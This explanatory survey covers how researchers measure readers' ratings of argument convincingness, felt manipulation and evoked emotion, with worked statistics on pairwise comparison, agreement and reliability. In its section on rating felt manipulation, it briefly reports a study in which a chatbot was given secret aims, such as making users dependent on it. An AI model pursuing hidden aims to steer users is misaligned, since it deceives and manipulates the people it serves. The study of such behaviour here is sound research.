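# How convincing, how manipulative, how moving: readers' ratings of persuasive arguments and how they relate

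## The three questions put to readers

Persuasion research relies heavily on readers' reports about themselves. A researcher shows someone an argument and asks how convincing it is, whether it makes them feel manipulated, and what emotion it evokes. Most studies collect one or two of these answers. ContArgA is the only corpus known so far to hold all three from the same people. Greschner, Weber and Klinger (2025) built it at the University of Bamberg and describe it in *Trust Me, I Can Convince You*. It contains 800 short arguments on matters such as mandatory retirement and polygamy, each read by five people.

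One argument in ContArgA is that drinking bottled water is directly linked to certain diseases, "even cancer". Readers answered three questions about such arguments: how convincing is it, do you feel manipulated by it, and what do you feel?

We can't predict from a reader's fear alone how convincing or manipulative she will find an argument. Suppose a reader, Anna, lost her father to cancer, and the last two words of the argument frighten her badly. She still finds it barely convincing, because the speaker cites no study and offers no mechanism. If she had read research on plastics that she thinks supports the claim, she would find the argument convincing, but she would be uneasy about it because she suspects that the speaker brought in cancer to scare people.

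### Arguments, conviction and belief

*Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) treats an argument simply as one or more premises that support a conclusion. An emotional appeal is an attempt to evoke an emotion in support of a claim. It is easy to confuse with the emotion that the wording conveys (expressed emotion) and the emotion that the reader feels (evoked emotion). Expressed and evoked emotion can differ, as when a flatly worded sentence about cancer terrifies a reader or a furious sentence amuses one.

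Persuasion is the process of changing what people think, or what they are prepared to do, by communicating with them. Convincingness is narrower. Greschner, Weber and Klinger define it as the quality of an argument that leads its audience to believe that the content is factually true or morally right. This sounds like a property of the text, but they measure it by asking each reader, and readers disagree. In *Categorical Emotions or Appraisals*, Greschner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) reproduce five ContArgA readers' ratings of an argument for subsidising fathers who stay at home with their children. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 1, 3, 4, 1 and 4. Only one of them is close to the average of 2.6, so it would be odd to call that average the argument's real convincingness. It is safer to treat convincingness as each reader's own judgement.

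Belief change, unlike a rating of convincingness, is the difference between the belief a person states before reading an argument and the one they state afterwards. Someone who gave up bottled water years ago may call the cancer argument extremely convincing without changing any belief, because they already agreed with its conclusion. The ContArgA researchers also recorded readers' stances before and after each argument. They regard an observed change of stance as "psychologically more valid" than a self-assessment, but for practical reasons their analysis relies on the self-assessment.

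### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is much harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea of getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. That alone would include both threatening someone at gunpoint and giving them a good reason, so philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. They disagree about what lies between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main attempts to define it, each of which works well for some familiar cases and poorly for others.

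On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal advertisement that worked as popular legend has it, making people buy something without deliberating. Few real tactics come close to that, so a more influential version holds that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits misdirection and gaslighting, but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly because their targets usually know what is going on.

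On the trickery account, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of a norm. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Proponents disagree about whether the belief or emotion must actually be faulty or the manipulator only has to think it is. Both versions have difficulty explaining peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work without tricking anyone.

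Another account treats manipulation as a form of pressure, more forceful than rational persuasion but less forceful than coercion. For example, a doctor might let a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient can still refuse, but doing so becomes awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way, so manipulation that relies on trickery needs another explanation.

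In *(Online) manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be open, and that its mark is carelessness about whether the chosen method reveals to the target any reasons to do, think or feel what the influencer wants. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word "carelessness" because it suggested lazy people, when manipulators are often painstaking schemers. He now calls this the indifference view. Suppose the speaker mentions cancer because the word reliably persuades audiences, and has never wondered whether bottled water causes it. On the indifference view, the speaker is manipulating the audience even if the claim turns out to be true.

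A loose version of the first account would make every emotional appeal manipulative, because it holds that every non-rational influence bypasses reason. By that definition, graphic warnings about smoking are manipulative, as are appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. Philosophers generally count this against the definition. Allowing that some emotional appeals engage reason would repair it, but one would still have to say which. The other accounts each add a condition that an appeal may or may not meet. An appeal is manipulative on the trickery account only if the emotion does not suit the situation, on the pressure account only if refusing has a bad consequence, and on the indifference account only if the speaker does not care whether the emotion points to a real reason.

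Chen and Eger similarly argue that an appeal to fear may be reasonable when there is enough evidence of serious danger, and manipulative when there is not. They ask whether the type of emotion fits the situation, whether its strength is proportionate to the evidence, and whether the appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms. Philosophers of emotion also distinguish between fitting and warranted emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, fear is fitting if its object is truly dangerous and warranted if the evidence indicates danger. A swimmer who panics at a realistic remote-controlled shark has a warranted fear that is not fitting. Anna's fear of bottled water could likewise be warranted by what she has read and still be mistaken.

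This limits what a reader's answer can show about manipulation. Readers can report whether they feel manipulated, but they can only infer the speaker's intent, and the two don't always match. If the hidden-influence account is right about some cases, the people a speaker manipulates most successfully will report that they don't feel manipulated. A wary reader may mistake a sincere and accurate warning for a scare tactic. Two readers may also have different ideas of manipulation, with one thinking of lies and the other of being pushed.

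### Logos, ethos, pathos and the description of emotion

The idea that emotion is an ordinary means of persuasion goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he held that a speech can persuade through its argument (logos), the character of the speaker (ethos) or the emotional state of the listener (pathos). The speaker has to establish ethos in the speech itself, by displaying practical intelligence, virtue and good will; an existing reputation does not count. Pathos works because emotions alter judgement. A judge in a friendly mood thinks the accused has done little or no wrong, while an angry judge thinks the opposite.

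Aristotle criticised earlier teachers of rhetoric for concentrating on ways to arouse and distract an audience, and he thought that people are most strongly convinced when they suppose that something has been proven. Current research still uses his threefold division, and a rating of evoked emotion bears most directly on pathos. Felt manipulation is harder to place, but it plausibly draws on ethos too, since a reader who doubts the speaker's good will has a reason to suspect the speaker's methods.

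Researchers have several ways to describe what a reader feels. The most familiar is a list of categories. The most common version of psychologist Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions contains anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's list adds trust and anticipation. Categories are easy for readers to understand, but they leave out how strong an emotion is and what caused it.

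An alternative places each feeling along two dimensions. Valence runs from bad to good, and arousal runs from sleepy to alert, in the wording of *There is no happiness in positive affect*. Excitement and tension are both high in arousal but differ in valence, while sadness is unpleasant and fairly low in arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so they are hard to tell apart on these two dimensions. Klinger (2023), in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?*, notes that arousal and intensity are related but distinct. Grief, for example, can be overwhelming and leave a person almost motionless.

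Appraisal theories explain emotions by how people evaluate a situation. Magda Arnold, who pioneered the approach in psychology, proposed that people judge a situation as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear then comes from appraising something as bad, not yet present, and hard to avoid. Later theorists added criteria such as responsibility, certainty and effort. People in different positions can appraise the same event differently, which helps explain why one argument evokes several emotions. A proposal to ban plastic bottles may frighten someone who works in a bottle factory and please someone else.

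Appraisal ratings can show differences between readers who name the same emotion. Two of the five readers of the argument about stay-at-home fathers named sadness, but one rated the argument's convincingness at 1 and the other at 4. The first gave the highest possible rating both for finding the argument unpleasant and for trying to shut it out of mind, while the second gave the lowest rating for each. These ratings are still open to a standing criticism of appraisal research, that people may report what they think would make an emotion appropriate rather than what caused it.

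### Ratings and correlations

Most of these answers are Likert ratings, choices on a short ordered scale such as 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "extremely". The order of the ratings is meaningful, but the steps between them may not be equal, since moving from 1 to 2 may be a bigger change of mind than moving from 3 to 4.

Researchers usually measure whether two sets of ratings move together with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive if people who give high ratings on one question tend to give high ratings on the other, negative if they tend to give low ones, and near zero if there is no straight-line tendency. Here are five invented readers of the bottled-water argument.

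| Reader | How convincing | How manipulated | How strong the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The average in every column is 3. Reader A is 2 below average on convincingness and 2 above on manipulation, and multiplying these distances gives −2 × 2 = −4. The products for all five readers add up to −9. To put this total on a scale from −1 to +1, we divide it by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared distances. Both sums are 10, so the divisor is also 10 and the correlation is −0.9. These readers find the argument less convincing the more manipulated they feel, with only a small irregularity at B and C.

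The same calculation for convincingness and strength of emotion gives exactly 0, even though the two are connected. The readers with the strongest feelings are A, who rejects the argument, and E, who accepts it completely. A might be angry and E relieved. A correlation measures only whether one rating steadily rises or falls as the other rises, so it can miss this relationship entirely when readers rate how strongly they felt but not which emotion they felt.

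Squaring the correlation coefficient gives the share of the variation in one rating that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. A correlation of −0.9 corresponds to 81 per cent, and one of −0.2 to only 4 per cent, even if a large sample leaves little doubt that the correlation is real. A correlation also does not show what causes what. Feeling manipulated might make readers find an argument less convincing, or readers who reject the conclusion might look for reasons to fault the speaker. Readers' existing opinions could also affect both ratings.

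One would expect convincingness and felt manipulation to be negatively correlated, though the correlation need not be perfect, since a reader can be both convinced and suspicious, like the second Anna. The relation between convincingness and evoked emotion is harder to predict. In Aristotle's account, emotion strongly affects judgement, but it can work against the speaker, and much may depend on whether the reader feels trust or anger. The relation between felt manipulation and evoked emotion depends on how readers judge emotional appeals. If they reason as the philosophers do, a strong feeling should make them suspicious mainly when the evidence does not warrant it. If they consider any appeal to their feelings a trick, a strong feeling should make them suspicious whatever the evidence.

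The three ratings may not reflect how much an argument changes a reader's beliefs. A reader can call an argument convincing because it supports what they already thought, or resent an argument that shifts their opinion. Testing whether the ratings track belief change requires comparing readers' beliefs before and after reading.

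## How convincingness is rated

The most direct way to learn how convincing someone finds an argument is to ask them to rate it. For ContArgA, Greschner and colleagues had participants imagine being at a town-hall meeting and describe where they would sit and what they would see. The participants then read that a speaker approaches the microphone and makes an argument. Among other questions, they answered "How convincing is this argument for you?" on a scale from 1 to 5, then did the same for a second argument.

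Ratings are easy to collect, and ContArgA needed only 4,000 in total. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list common problems with rating scales. Two people may give the same item different numbers, and one person may give it different numbers on different days. Some people favour one part of the scale, often the middle, and some want to answer between two points.

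### Choosing between two arguments

These problems have led many researchers to ask readers to compare arguments instead. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, thought that a direct score for a single argument depends too much on the reader's beliefs and background. They took arguments from two debate websites and paired each one with every other argument on the same side of the same debate, so that readers could not just pick the side they agreed with. Five crowd workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs. They could choose either argument or call the two equally convincing, and they had to write a short reason.

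One pair of arguments was about compulsory physical education. The first writer, who spelled poorly, blamed 112,000 deaths on a lack of exercise, and the second insulted the children of rich parents. Four workers preferred the first argument, mostly for its statistics or its focus on health. The fifth called it a tie because neither writer cited any evidence.

Comparing every pair of arguments takes many judgements. Thirty arguments make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and sixty make 1,770. Comparisons are useful for ranking only if they are roughly transitive, meaning that readers who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, checked this at IBM and found that it held for 96.2 per cent of 892 sets of three arguments. Habernal and Gurevych found that contradictions arose sooner when they kept the ties, which suggests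 that people are less consistent about calling two arguments equal than about choosing the more convincing one.

The next step is to turn choices into scores. Habernal and Gurevych used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) explains. A common alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed to rank competitors in sports. It gives each argument a positive number, its strength. In the form that Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, use, the probability that a reader prefers A to B is

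P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

In an invented example, fifteen readers compare each pair of three arguments, A, B and C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit their choices exactly.

| Pair | Choices | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 for A, 5 for B | 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3 |
| B and C | 10 for B, 5 for C | 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3 |
| A and C | 12 for A, 3 for C | 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5 |

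Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If A never lost, its estimated strength would grow without limit. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical penalty to guard against such extreme values.

In a Bradley-Terry model, only the ratios between arguments' strengths affect the probability that a reader prefers one to another. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so the scores can't show whether an argument convinced anybody. A reader who finds argument A very unconvincing and B even worse will still choose A, whereas a rating scale would record the lowest score for both.

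Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. If twelve readers compare two arguments, and six choose A, two choose B and four call it a tie, ignoring the ties makes A three times as strong as B. Robinson and colleagues give each side half a win when a debate ends in a draw, which would make the count here 8 to 4 and A twice as strong. Ocampo and colleagues count each tie as one win for each side, which gives 10 to 6 and a ratio of about 1.7. All three rules rank A above B in this example, but they give different estimates of how much stronger it is. Other versions of the model estimate the probability of a tie separately.

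The standard model also treats all readers as equally reliable. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) offers a version that estimates each rater's quality along with each item's strength.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each answer. A reader sees four arguments and picks the most and least convincing. If she picks A as the most convincing and D as the least, we know that she ranks A above B, C and D, and ranks B and C above D. Her two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

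An argument's score is the share of its appearances in which readers picked it as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst, so scores run from −1 to +1. If an argument appears in eight sets of four, and readers pick it as best five times and as worst once, its score is 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale by having people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. They repeatedly split the answers into two random halves and checked how well the rankings from the halves matched. With the full data, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17 respectively. Best-worst scaling needed only about 30 per cent as many answers as the rating scale to reach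 0.95.

These were words and short phrases, though. The savings may be smaller for arguments of a hundred words each, because four of those are harder to hold in mind and compare than four words.

### Convincing to whom?

Researchers have asked readers quite different questions about convincingness, though they often treat the resulting scores as measures of one thing. In ContArgA, the question is how convincing an argument is "for you". Habernal and Gurevych told workers to be objective and not to judge whether the claims were true. IBM's readers compared arguments by choosing the one that "most people" would have preferred. For single arguments, they judged whether they would recommend the argument to a friend preparing a speech, regardless of their own opinion.

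Anna, the reader whose father died of cancer, could answer each of these questions differently without being mistaken. The bottled-water argument barely convinces her, but she may still expect most people to prefer it to a dull argument about litter. She might not recommend it to a friend, who would look foolish if someone in the audience asked for the evidence.

Argumentation theorists have long distinguished an argument that persuades its audience from one that deserves to. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) tried to rate both in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They selected 320 texts from Habernal and Gurevych's collection, and three expert annotators scored them from 1 to 3 on fifteen qualities. These included cogency (premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion), effectiveness (success in persuading the audience)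 and emotional appeal.

Emotional appeal correlated only weakly with effectiveness (0.31). This is lower than one might expect, since the annotators' definition of a successful emotional appeal was one that makes the audience more open to the author's arguments. A likely reason, according to Wachsmuth and colleagues, is that the majority score for emotional appeal was 2 for 235 of the 304 texts that all three annotators considered argumentative. Many arguments made no use of emotion, which may have hidden the effect of those that did.

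A companion study, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), compared the experts' ratings with the crowd's choices for 736 pairs of the same arguments. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree about every pair and −1 if they disagree about every pair. The crowd's choices matched the experts' ratings of overall quality best, at 0.64, and those of emotional appeal worst, at 0.38. Ordinary readers' judgments of which argument is more convincing therefore overlap a good deal with experts' judgments of quality, but the two are far from interchangeable.

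IBM's researchers wanted to score many more arguments than they could compare in pairs. Toledo and colleagues collected about 6,300 arguments and scored each by the share of readers who said they would recommend it. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, extended the approach to 30,497 arguments with ten readers each. They kept the yes/no question because readers would have used a finer scale in different ways.

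An average of yes/no answers is easy to misread as a measure of enthusiasm. A score of 0.7 means that about 70 per cent of readers would recommend the argument, and it could be that high even if nobody was enthusiastic. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) describes such averages as an attempt at a general, more objective score that leaves out the individual reader's situation. They are well suited to choosing material for a speech, but they don't record what any particular reader found convincing.

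### Strict readers, lenient readers and the bottom of the scale

Even if everyone answers the same question, a 3 may mean different things to different readers. For example, a strict reader might rate five arguments 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, while a lenient reader rates them 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3. Both give the last argument a 3, but that is the strict reader's highest rating and the lenient reader's lowest.

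A z-score is the number of standard deviations a rating is above or below that reader's own average. The standard deviation measures how widely the reader's ratings are spread. The strict reader's average is 1.6 and the lenient reader's is 4.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.8. The strict reader's 3 becomes (3 − 1.6) / 0.8 = +1.75, and the lenient reader's 3 becomes (3 − 4.4) / 0.8 = −1.75.

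This correction assumes that readers differ in how they use the scale, not in how convinced they are. If the lenient reader really was persuaded by almost everything, converting her ratings to z-scores removes that information. The correction also requires a fair number of ratings from each person. Each ContArgA survey covers two arguments, although people could take part up to forty times. If someone rated only two arguments and scored them differently, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, whether the ratings were 1 and 5 or 3 and 4.

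Z-scores can't correct a floor effect, which occurs when many ratings are at the bottom of the scale and can't go any lower. In the experts' ratings, 231 of 304 texts had a majority score of 1 for rebutting foreseeable objections, and only one had a 3. These scores can't be used to distinguish among the 231 texts. A floor effect can also spoil an experiment. If readers rate an argument at 1.2 on average, adding a fallacy can lower the average by at most 0.2, however bad the fallacy is.

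### How far readers agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which a majority of readers gave the same answer, but it also makes agreement look highest. If three people choose at random among three scores, all three differ in only six of the 27 possible outcomes, so a majority appears 78 per cent of the time by chance, and more often if people favour one of the scores. Wachsmuth and colleagues' three experts reached a majority on emotional appeal for 94.4 per cent of texts, but all three agreed on only 42.8 per cent.

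Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when two people sort the same items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers each say yes to half of the arguments, they will agree on about 50 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

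Plain kappa treats a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. A common version squares the gaps, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points counts as 16.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of readers and can handle missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among the arguments. For example, two readers might rate one argument 1 and 2, a second 3 and 3, and a third 5 and 4. The squared differences within each pair are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six ratings is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4, or about 0.83.

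Agreement about arguments is usually much lower than that. For the experts' ratings, alpha was 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Both figures come from the two annotators who agreed most, and selecting annotators this way raises alpha. In a pilot study with seven annotators, alpha for the whole group never exceeded 0.22, while for the three who agreed most it was between 0.23 and 0.60, depending on the quality they were rating. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had five readers compare each pair in their experiment with rewritten arguments. A majority agreed on 62 to 85 per cent of the convincingness judgements, depending on the dataset, but all five agreed on at most 16 per cent.

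Readers seem to agree more when they compare two arguments than when they judge one. At IBM, Toledo and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.42 for comparisons and 0.1 for single judgements. Part of this gap arises because they wanted pairs with a clear winner, so they paired only arguments whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2. The two tasks also used different questions, so the figures don't show how much comparison alone improves agreement.

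Some studies can't report agreement between readers. According to Ocampo and colleagues, each of the 13,952 comparisons in a widely used set has only one crowd worker's answer. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists another corpus in which some arguments have a single annotator.

### Error or a real difference?

Agreement may be low because readers answer carelessly or waver between two numbers, in which case the disagreement is error, or because they hold clear but different opinions.

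IBM's scoring method fits the first explanation better, because Gretz and colleagues gave more weight to readers who tended to agree with others. There is some evidence that this helps. When the weighted and unweighted averages ranked a pair of arguments differently, a new group of readers sided with the weighted average 59 per cent of the time. Weighting makes sense if the aim is to predict what most people will prefer, but it reduces the influence of a thoughtful reader with unusual views in the same way as that of someone who clicks at random.

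Robinson and colleagues, by contrast, attribute low agreement to the subjective nature of persuasiveness. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of debate excerpts for persuasiveness, with an alpha of only 0.188. The researchers note that the overall ranking of debaters was stable, but we would expect this whether the disagreement came from subjectivity or random error, because random errors also cancel out over thousands of judgements.

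One round of ratings isn't enough to show whether readers really disagree, so it would help to ask the same people again. Imagine that Anna rates an argument 2 and Ben rates it 4, and both rate it again a month later. If their ratings stay the same, they really disagree. If Anna now says 4 and Ben says 2, the average and the gap between them are the same as before, but there is little reason to think that they ever had different opinions.

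Kiritchenko and Mohammad did ask the same people some questions twice, though about words and phrases. People gave a different answer 37 per cent of the time, with an average change of 1.27 points on the nine-point scale, and changes became more common as more time passed between the two answers. Toledo and colleagues had the crowd judge 500 pairs of arguments again a few months later, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.81. But they compared the percentage of readers who chose each argument, so the result shows that the group's preferences were fairly stable, not how many individuals changed their minds.

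Having people rate the same argument twice is an imperfect way to measure error in their ratings. They may remember their first answer if asked again after ten minutes, and after six months they may have learned something about the topic, in which case a changed rating would not be an error.

### How unreliable ratings shrink correlations

Error matters for the relations between the three ratings because it makes correlations look weaker than they are. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that is not random error. If the errors in two ratings are unrelated to each other, then

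observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Unreliable ratings make the observed correlation between two measures weaker than the true one, an effect called attenuation. Suppose that convincingness and felt manipulation have a true correlation of −0.4 and that each rating has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about −0.4 multiplied by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.2. A researcher who overlooked attenuation would report that one rating accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in the other, when the true figure is 16 per cent.

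A reliability of 0.5 is not unusually low. When Toledo and colleagues divided the answers about each argument into two groups of at least seven, the two groups' average scores correlated at 0.53. Gretz and colleagues got 0.42 with groups of five. These figures are for averages, and a single answer is a much less reliable guide to what other readers will think. The Spearman-Brown formula, which can estimate the reliability of one answer from that of an average, gives roughly 0.14 for the first study and 0.13 for the second. If both ratings were that unreliable, a true correlation of −0.4 between them would appear as about −0.06.

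Those figures count every difference between readers as error. This is appropriate for estimating an argument's average appeal, but not for testing whether a person who feels manipulated is also less convinced. For that, the relevant reliability is how consistently the same person answers. It could be much higher, and measuring it requires asking people the same question more than once.

The true correlation cannot be reliably recovered by reversing the formula and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both ratings have a reliability of 0.14, an observed correlation of −0.2 becomes −1.4, which is impossible. The formula also fails when the two ratings share errors. A reader who is irritable that day may rate an argument as less convincing and more manipulative, which makes the observed correlation stronger than the true one.

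## How felt manipulation is rated

Studies of "manipulation" may measure what the author intended, the techniques trained coders find in the text, the intention a reader attributes to the author, or what the reader feels. These can differ for the same argument.

An author's intention is the hardest to establish, because authors can lie about it. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up the manipulation themselves. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot secret aims, such as making users more dependent on it. Two trained raters then scored a sample of 17 conversations. They gave identical scores to 13 conversations when rating from 1 to 5 how far the chatbot had pursued a hidden aim, but to only six when rating how manipulative it had been. Even trained raters seem to agree less about manipulation than about a hidden aim.

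Coders can mark the techniques in a text without knowing the author's intention. In *From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked sentences in Polish dialogues that used any of eleven emotional techniques, such as inducing guilt or fear. The researchers considered this labelling "highly subjective", so three psychologists corrected it. They found none of the techniques in nine of the 247 dialogues. Only one psychologist checked each dialogue, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed. In the bottled-water argument, a coder could mark "even cancer" as an appeal to fear whether or not the claim is true or frightens anyone.

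### What readers are asked

In ContArgA, readers answered the question "Do you feel manipulated by this argument?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Greschner and colleagues describe the answers as the perceived degree of manipulative intent, but the question mentions neither the speaker nor an intention. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 "how manipulative do you think the conversational partner was", and explained that this meant having "a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards". In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a headline or other short text "is manipulative". An older scale from advertising research includes the item "The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways that I don't like."

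If Anna hears the bottled-water argument from a speaker who openly campaigns against plastic, she could give a different answer to each question without contradicting herself.

| What Anna rates | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she feels manipulated | Yes, strongly | The word "cancer" upset her before she had thought about the claim |
| Whether the speaker is pushing a hidden incentive | Not at all | The speaker's aim is obvious |
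| Whether the statement is manipulative | Somewhat | It would frighten most people without giving them any evidence |
| Whether the speaker manipulated the audience in ways she dislikes | No | She doesn't mind a scare tactic if people buy less plastic |

Defining manipulation in the question makes people more likely to judge the same thing, but the definition may leave out cases that people ordinarily call manipulative, such as a guilt trip with an obvious purpose, which involves no hidden incentive. The definition also covers secret steering that is good for the user, and Shen and colleagues gave some chatbots hidden aims of that kind. They therefore asked separately whether the chatbot had good intentions, whether it was pushing the user towards a harmful decision, and whether it was pushing them towards a beneficial one.

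### Campbell's scale

The advertising item comes from a scale that the marketing researcher Margaret Campbell published in 1995. It measures how far consumers infer that an advertiser is trying to persuade them by inappropriate, unfair or manipulative means. Jansen (2021), in *Differences in Persuasion Knowledge and Persuasion*, a bachelor's thesis, reprints all six items. Besides the one about disliked manipulation, they are:

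- the way the ad tries to persuade people seems acceptable;
- the ad was annoying because the advertiser seemed to be trying to "inappropriately manage or control" the audience;
- the viewer didn't mind the ad, because it tried to be persuasive "without being excessively manipulative";
- the ad was fair in what it said and showed;
- the ad as a whole was fair or unfair, on a seven-point scale between the two words.

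Campbell studied when attention-getting tactics make viewers suspicious. In her account, suspicion depends on what viewers and the advertiser each invest and how each benefits. If a commercial shows a lost child for 25 seconds before revealing that it is selling car insurance, viewers have invested attention and sympathy and got little in return, while the advertiser has gained an audience. She found that the more manipulative intent consumers inferred, the less an advertisement persuaded them, so a tactic can get attention and still harm the advertiser.

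Jansen describes one exception, a 2013 study by Aguirre-Rodriguez that compared two ways of saying that an offer was limited. One advertisement said that over 500,000 people had already responded, and the other said that supply was restricted. Appeals to high demand made people keener to buy, even though they also led them to infer more manipulative intent.

In Jansen's own experiment, 230 Dutch and Vietnamese participants each saw one of three advertisements for orange juice. Scores ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning that people inferred less manipulation. A neutral advertisement averaged 5.37, one that used scarcity 4.72, and one that appealed to people's sense that they should return favours 4.74. The scale seems to register these tactics, but the exact figures are less trustworthy because Jansen excluded some participants after finding that the data were not normally distributed.

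A bigger problem is that three of the six items are about fairness or acceptability and don't mention manipulation. A viewer who notices a trick and admires it could score much like one who noticed nothing. The scale also overlaps with the attitudes that researchers use it to predict. Jansen found that people who inferred more manipulative intent liked the advertisement less, but measured liking by asking whether it was pleasant, good and nice. Anyone who agrees with the scale's statement that they were "annoyed by this ad" is likely to score low on those questions too, so at least part of the correlation may come from asking people twice whether they disliked the advertisement. Jansen also found that these people were less willing to buy, which is better evidence because that question was about choosing the brand.

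Researchers have also interpreted the same scale differently. Jansen uses it to measure persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about persuaders' tactics and aims, while *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* uses it to study how people perceive a persuader's deceptive intent. The items don't quite measure either. Kellogg Insight (2017), a business school's magazine, describes research in which customers considered some marketing tactics inherently manipulative but others, such as citing third-party rankings, legitimate. A score that indicates little inferred manipulation therefore doesn't mean that a shopper is naive, because she may know exactly why an advertisement mentions a good ranking and still consider it fair.

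### Feeling tricked and feeling pushed

Reactance is the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Research on it uses measures of that threat that are similar, but not identical, to measures of manipulation. *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a study of preselected options in online shopping, included both kinds. It measured manipulative intent with four items adapted from an advertising scale, including whether the preselected option served "its own goals" rather than helping the shopper. As a proxy for the threat to freedom, it used four items on "compulsive feeling" adapted from research on pop-up advertisements.

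The first set is about what the option was for, and the second is about how constrained the shopper felt. An order such as "Stop buying bottled water now" threatens a reader's freedom without hiding anything, while flattery may hide a great deal and still leave her feeling free. In ContArgA, a reader who felt tricked and one who felt pushed could give the same rating. Separate questions about trickery and pressure would help distinguish the two.

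### One question or several?

Using several items reduces the effect of random error. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is high if people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. It is different from Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between readers. Jansen found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 for Campbell's six items. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single item of that quality would have a reliability of about 0.55. If felt manipulation and convincingness had a true correlation of −0.4, and readers rated convincingness without error, researchers would observe a correlation of about −0.38 with six items and −0.30 with one.

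Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements also limits the effect of people who tend to agree with everything. Someone who completely agrees that an advertisement is acceptable and that it is manipulative ends up near the middle of Campbell's scale, but could give the highest possible rating on a single question.

But a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures manipulation. The four adapted items in *Beyond Standard Defaults* have an alpha of 0.92. Yet one is about whether the option was intended to influence the shopper's choice, which could also be true of honest advice, and another is about whether the option was "unusual". Averaging a scale's items can also hide differences that matter, such as when someone finds an advertisement fair but annoying. *Development of the Persuasion Knowledge Scales of Sponsored Content (PKS-SC)* (2018) reports that scholars measure persuasion knowledge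 in very different ways, and proposes separate scales for nine components.

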